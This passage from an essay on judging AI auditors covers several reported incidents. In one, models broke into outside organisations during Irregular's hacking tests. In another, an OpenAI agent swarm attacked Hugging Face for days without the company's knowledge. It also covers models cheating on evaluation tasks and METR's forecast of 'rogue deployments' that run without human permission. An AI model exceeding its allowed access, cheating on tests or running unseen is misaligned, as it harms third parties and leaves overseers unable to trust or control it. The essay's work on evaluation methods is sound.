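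The number of failures is also disputed. Irregular says all the public disclosures refer to one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. Woodward is right about the harm, because each organisation that a model broke into is a separate victim. But the number of separate mistakes matters more for judging Irregular's skill. Suppose a careless evaluator is twice as likely as a careful one to make a mistake like this. One mistake would then double the odds that Irregular is careless, while four independent mistakes would multiply them by 16. Readers can't tell which calculation is closer to the truth because, as Woodward says of Irregular's postmortem, "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

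The news also came out slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four developers in late July but the public learned in stages, with Google's incident disclosed last. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* dates that incident to May. Anyone who compared evaluators in August would have had an incomplete record.

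The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, set a better example when models misbehaved in its own tests. According to The Record, it named the models, reported how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

None of these accounts shows whether Irregular's conclusions about the models were right, since an evaluator can run an unsafe test and still measure a model's abilities correctly.

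### Faults in the tests themselves

The public can also learn whether a test could answer the question. Some ExploitGym tasks turned out to be unintentionally impossible, because nobody could break into the target software in the required way. Failing an impossible task is no evidence about a model's ability, and passing one suggests that the model cheated.

OpenAI found a different fault in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can repair real software. Its audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the test. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the test, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the test no longer had much value as a measure of coding ability.

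In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its own test made up of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems.

These corrections are partial difficulty results. An auditor who argued from the old SWE-bench scores that a model was too weak at programming to be dangerous was relying partly on problems whose tests could reject correct solutions. The corrections don't show whether the auditor's conclusion was false, but researchers found the faults by examining the tests, without waiting for a system to cause harm.

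However, OpenAI's audit examined problems that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find checks that accept wrong solutions. Such checks could matter just as much in a safety audit, since they might make a weak safeguard look strong.

### How slowly a record builds

Even if the truth about every audited system became public, readers would need to see the results of many audits to recognise a good auditor. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI auditors are right.

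Suppose a skilled auditor is right 80% of the time and an unskilled one 60%. A reader starts with even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 that the auditor is skilled. Each correct opinion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each wrong one halves them. It is easier to add the logarithms of these factors than to multiply them. If the auditor is in fact skilled, each checked opinion adds on average

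0.8 × ln(1.33) + 0.2 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.092.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.0, so the reader needs about 33 checked opinions on average. An auditor who completes five audits a year would take more than six years to produce them.

Readers need much longer to judge an auditor's skill from clean opinions about rare failures. Suppose 2% of systems would fail publicly after release, and a skilled auditor catches half of those beforehand while an unskilled one passes everything. About 1% of the systems the skilled auditor passes will fail, compared with 2% for the unskilled one. Each clean opinion that holds up multiplies the odds that the auditor is skilled by only 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and each failure roughly halves them. If the auditor is skilled, each clean opinion adds an average of about 0.003 to the natural log of those odds, so the reader needs roughly 1,000 opinions.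 Of 1,000 approved systems, about 10 of the skilled auditor's would fail publicly, compared with about 20 of the unskilled one's.

No auditor is likely to issue 1,000 clean opinions on frontier systems soon. By the time one did, it would probably have replaced most of its staff and methods, so readers could learn little about the current team from its early opinions.

Both calculations also assume that an auditor's mistakes are independent. If one blind spot causes several wrong opinions, as one open connection caused several of the breaches, readers need a longer record.

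### Warnings that remove their own evidence

Suppose auditors A and B each warn against ten AI systems, and the developers shelve all 20. Nine of the systems A warned against were dangerous, but only one of B's was. Because nobody sees how the systems would have behaved in use, both auditors have the same public record of ten warnings and no disasters, and the public can't tell that A's warnings were more accurate.

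Investigators may also be unable to test a model after an incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the investigators could not run tests on it. Deactivating it was a sensible precaution, but unless OpenAI restores access, outsiders cannot learn how the model would have behaved under other conditions.

An auditor's record is also misleading when developers fix the faults it reports. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR that testing and fixing often alternate before a release. Suppose 90% of one auditor's warnings are correct, but only 20% of another's. If developers repair 95% of the real faults before release, 4.5% of the systems the first auditor warned about will fail, compared with 1% for the second, so both will seem to have raised mostly false alarms.

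Repairs can also make a poor auditor look good. An auditor who examines the system after others have found the faults and the developer has fixed them can pass it without doing much work.

An auditor can preserve some of this evidence by publishing the findings it made before the developer responded. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI systems automating research. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published both its original review and an updated one and explained the differences. If the developer also confirms each fault and when it was repaired, readers can credit the auditor with preventing a failure.

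### The results that would help most

Planting faults would probably be the fastest way to tell skilled auditors from unskilled ones. Suppose skilled auditors find 80% of planted faults and unskilled ones find 20%. Each fault found then multiplies the odds that the auditor is skilled by four, and each fault missed divides them by four, so the odds pass 20 to 1 once the auditor has found three more faults than it has missed. A skilled auditor would reach that point after five planted faults on average, whereas it would take 1,000 clean opinions about systems that rarely fail.

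The organisers would have to publish what the auditors found and missed, and how many days they had. The test environment also needs planted faults. For example, someone could secretly open a connection that leads only to a decoy server, then see how long the evaluator takes to notice.

Repeat audits by a second team would help most with measurements. Without seeing METR's decisions, a second team could decide which of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were cheating. If the two teams disagreed often, readers would know that the 11.3-hour figure depended on METR's judgement. Buck thinks producing facts and analysing evidence may need quite different skills, so a team that can repeat the measurements may not be the right one to review the conclusions.

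METR tentatively plans to repeat its Frontier Risk exercise in late 2026. This will be useful, but it will presumably cover newer models, so it will not show whether METR was right about the old ones.

Auditors could test their broader judgements by making dated predictions. METR's first Frontier Risk Report comes close. It concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit this forecast, since hundreds of agents worked together for days without OpenAI's knowledge. But OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the attack counts as a rogue deployment. The forecast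 would be easier to score if METR had specified a date, a test and a threshold.

After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, METR predicted that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement, consistent with that forecast, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. Revisiting forecasts is a good habit, but METR scored its own forecast here, and readers would learn more if another team did the scoring.

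The most informative predictions are about events that could easily go either way, such as which of ten safeguards will survive a public test on a given date. If skilled auditors got about 80% of such predictions right and unskilled ones about 60%, a reader would need 33 checked predictions to tell the two groups apart. Four audits with ten predictions each would provide enough, as long as the ten predictions did not all depend on the same assumption.
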